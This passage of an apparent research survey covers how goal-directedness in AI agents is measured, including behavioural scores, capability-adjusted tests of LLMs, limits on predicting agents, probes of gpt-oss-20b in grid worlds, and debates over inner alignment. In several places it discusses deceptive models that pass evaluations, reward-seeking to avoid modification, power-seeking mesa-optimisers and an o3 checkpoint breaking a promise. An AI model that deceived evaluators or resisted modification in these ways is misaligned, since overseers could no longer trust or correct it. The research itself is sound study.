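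The score measures the evidence for a goal. If the mouse made 20 such choices, the total would be about 3.9, or odds of roughly 47 to 1 in favour of a cheese-seeking mouse over one that moves at random. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. Doubling the utility function does not change the score, and the score is zero for anything the agent cannot affect.

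If nobody knows the goal, the method takes the highest score over a family of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small grid with a cliff and widened the goal area from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell as the area grew, because many policies would reach an easy goal without aiming for it. The highest score over the family stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

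Trivial objectives are a problem here too. A policy that never varies gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so the experimenter has to choose which outcomes count. Scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal very little.

The score also describes only the situations in which it was measured. In the CoinRun training levels, for example, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" score the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal, unlike a spurious one, would still predict behaviour after the situation changes, but they leave measuring this to future work.

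One of their theorems shows why a means can look like an end. If an agent's actions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for pursuing the intermediate outcome as for pursuing the final one. So if a model's actions affect its chances of avoiding modification only through the grader's score, the model will look at least as directed at the score as at avoiding modification, even if it cares only about avoiding modification. This makes it hard to tell terminal from instrumental reward-seeking while graders still have power over the model.

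### Taking capability into account

A low score on a task may mean that an agent lacks skill or that it is not trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

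$R_\pi$ is the agent's return on the task and $R_{\pi_0}$ is the return from acting at random. The maximum is over all policies with the agent's level of the relevant skills. An agent that makes full use of limited skills scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each reading is off by about 10%. In a separate, easier task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors from the easier task to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building them.

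With four blocks, picking two at random gives a tower of 15 cm on average, and knowing every height exactly would give 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough that it could build towers averaging 16.8 cm, but the towers it actually builds average 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is then $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15)$, or about 0.67.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, most of them from 2024, on this task and three others, including arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for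 it" improved its towers, but not to the level its skills allowed.

No model did perfectly when it had to both plan and build the two towers. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored close to 1, because the score separates effort from skill and both models had used the skills they had. They were also near the ceiling on the other tasks, which leaves little room to compare the much stronger models released since.

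The method measures only how hard a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that a model trained to keep its answers short may score poorly because it is pursuing brevity instead. A high score doesn't identify the model's motive either. A model that cared about the user, a reward-seeker that expected tall towers to earn reward, and a deceptive model that wanted to pass the test would all build the towers equally carefully.

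### Proved limits on prediction from behaviour

Better scores would not remove the uncertainty about new situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer with unlimited data from the training environment could predict about an agent's behaviour in new environments. They assume that the agent uses a model of the world to make decisions, that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in training, and that the agent always picks the option it expects to be best. In their main theorems, the observer even knows the agent's goal.

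Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible recover. It will now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone the same blood pressure. In the training data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. Among them, treatment A always worked and treatment B worked half the time. This group therefore contributes $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$ to A's advantage in the overall recovery rate.

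The training data do not show how the other 60% would respond once the drug had changed their blood pressure. The system might believe that A would then cure all of them and B none, or the reverse. The advantage it expects from A, $\Delta$, could therefore be anywhere in the range

$$0.2 - 0.6 \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; 0.2 + 0.6$$

that is, from −0.4 to 0.8. The range includes both signs, so the observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose. If 80% of the patients in training had had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, the range would have been $0.4 \pm 0.2$. The observer could then have been certain that the system would choose A.

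The general theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. Watching the agent in more environments narrows the range of decisions it might make. If the agent learns only that something about the patients' blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision from its behaviour in training.

Not knowing the agent's goal makes prediction harder still. Bellot and colleagues consider a system whose learned idea of recovery differs from the doctors' measure. If the two agree in at least 90% of the cases that the doctors count as recoveries, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how they are related, the range runs from −1 to 1 and the data are useless. An observer of a deceptive model would have no good basis for assuming at least 90% agreement.

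These limits are compatible with Amin and Singh's result that a few well-chosen environments can identify a reward function. Amin and Singh let the experimenter watch the agent in new environments, whereas Bellot and colleagues ask what can be predicted before anyone observes it there. Developers often have to make such predictions because some situations are too dangerous or expensive to stage. Partial knowledge of the mechanisms behind an agent's decisions can narrow the range of possible behaviour, which is one reason to look inside the network as well.

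### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues combine the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at ICML in 2026. They gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal in 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% in 15-by-15 grids.

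The researchers then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't alter a grid's difficulty, and none made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. An agent with a habit like "move right" might have done worse, but only if the original grids favoured that direction. Otherwise, the habit would have helped about as often as it hurt. The model's high accuracy in randomly generated grids is better evidence that it was heading for the goal.

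In the grids with keys, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run when a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

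Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually mean progress in a game. Its behaviour resembles that of the keys-and-chests agent, but it still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs without a door. The useless key distracted the model without replacing its goal, so these runs do not meet Langosco and colleagues' condition of low reward.

To test whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong goal or a wrong picture of the grid, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. Before the model began its written reasoning, the probes identified about 75% of squares correctly. On average, they placed the model and its goal less than two squares from their true positions, but they were much worse at finding walls. After the reasoning, the share of squares they identified correctly fell to 60%.

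Probes for the model's plans changed in a different way:

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning seems to make the model's activations represent less about the grid's layout and the model's longer plans, and more about its next move. The accuracy for five moves is far above chance but low. The study doesn't show that the model compares alternative routes, so it may have a rough plan without having searched for one.

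Arghal and colleagues' most useful analysis compared the model's moves with the maps the probes reconstructed. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. A purely behavioural test would have counted these moves as evidence against the model having the goal.

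The figure is probably too high, because some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, especially in open grids, where two directions are often equally good. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (86.9% against 82.5%, averaged over grid sizes), so the model must have had information that the probes missed. Patching a single layer did not change the model's moves, so the study does not establish that the model acts on the map that the probes read.

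### The objection that goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither the behavioural nor the mechanistic approach measures goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score only describes how well some formal model fits a system.

One of their arguments is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to a goal always produces another goal, and the same behaviour may fit both. The problem appears on a small scale in MacDermott and colleagues' grid, where the agent looked more strongly directed at the nearest goal squares than at the whole goal area.

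They also argue that the result depends on the formal model. MacDermott and colleagues' method describes one agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. A researcher then needs game theory and assumptions about what each mouse knows and whether the mice cooperate, and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

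Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network does not avoid the problem. Researchers have to train a probe on examples of systems with and without a goal, so its results depend on the idea of a goal they used to choose those examples. In one project that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise, researchers trained a classifier on the activations of networks that had learned from sparse or dense rewards, and treated sparse rewards as the mark of goal-directedness. Two networks can also pursue the same goal through quite different internal mechanisms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow.

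To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, but their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence about the studies of game-playing agents. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a weak sense, and raw weights are hard to interpret because the units in a hidden layer can swap places without changing what the network does. The maze and Sokoban researchers instead read activations while the agent was playing and edited them to see whether its behaviour changed.

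The best reply to the general argument accepts that a goal is a description and judges it by its predictions in new situations. The observer chooses which goals to compare, but has no say in which of them turns out to predict correctly. Several results from earlier experiments can serve as a test:

- "Reach the end wall" and "move right" are the kind of finely different goals that Rajcic and Søgaard have in mind. The permeable wall separated them, and the CoinRun agent went through it all 114 times it got there.
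- Brown and Young's object scores predicted an agent's preference in about 90% of the held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties.
- "It does what the grader rewards" implied that the late o3 checkpoint would be honest if it believed the grader wanted honesty, and it broke its promise in only 9% of those runs.

Some attributions did badly on the same test. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned models on different kinds of bad data, a single "bad character" was a poor predictor of which behaviours would change. The maze agent that had trained with cheese in a 5 by 5 region usually went to the cheese, so "go to the corner" described it poorly. These failures support the reply, because an attribution measures something only if some result could count against it.

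Claims about a network's internals have to pass the same test. The cheese channels passed, because editing them sent the maze agent to the predicted place more often than before. The critic's value estimates in CoinRun failed, because they suggested the agent would stop at the wall, but it didn't. Look-ahead in the chess network passed only partly, because later layers sometimes overrode it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes tests of this kind, which use interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores one.

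The reply gives no way to choose between two goals that no available test separates. The deceptive model is the extreme case, because the hypothesis that it wants what its developers want would predict its behaviour correctly in every test and fail afterwards. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing systems in realistic simulations with several agents instead of trying to measure their goals, but a model that recognised the simulation could behave well there too. They accept that goal-directedness measures can still be useful in practice if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

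### What "inner alignment" should mean

Researchers still disagree about how much the phrase "inner alignment" should cover. Hubinger's written usage is the narrowest. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, he considers the broad sense, in which capabilities generalise and the objective does not, but writes that "only the more specific definition is inner alignment". He calls the broader property objective robustness.

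Researchers distinguish the two definitions less sharply in conversation. Hubinger said on AXRP that inner alignment meant making a model's eventual goal match the loss function, and only then introduced mesa-objectives and mesa-optimisers. A co-author of the 2019 paper has admitted to using the terms outside their original context, as many others do.

Others would formally adopt the broad usage. One reader of the 2021 CoinRun work suggested calling every failure of objective robustness an inner alignment failure, and using "mesa-optimisation failure" for the special case. Some supporters of the generalisation-focused approach go further and define inner alignment as acceptable behaviour in deployment, without mentioning objectives.

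Anyone who broadens the definition of outer or inner alignment has to check that it still fits with the definition of the other. Suppose a reward function gives 100 points for walking through lava, but no training level contains lava. If outer alignment requires only good behaviour in training, this reward function is outer aligned. If inner alignment means scoring well on the reward function, a policy that walks into lava is inner aligned, and the system counts as aligned in both senses.

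To prevent this, one of the two terms has to cover every situation that might come up. Hubinger includes this requirement in outer alignment, so the lava reward is not outer aligned, while the generalisation-focused approach includes it in inner alignment, so the policy is not inner aligned.

Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralisation and mesa-optimisation "two distinct behaviors", either of which can occur without the other. The CoinRun agent appears to show only goal misgeneralisation, and the Sokoban planner, on the looser reading, appears to show only mesa-optimisation.

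They also point out that a mesa-optimiser with the right objective could still cause harm by the means it chooses. For instance, a system that wanted to make accurate predictions might make self-fulfilling ones. A mesa-optimiser might also deceive people or seek power during training, whereas goal misgeneralisation, as they define it, happens only out of distribution.

They concede in a footnote that the distinction depends on what counts as optimisation. With a broad enough definition of mesa-optimisation, goal misgeneralisation may be the same thing as misaligned mesa-optimisation. But that definition would also make the CoinRun agent a mesa-optimiser. Researchers would then need another word for the route-building that the Sokoban network does and that, as far as anyone knows, the CoinRun agent does not.
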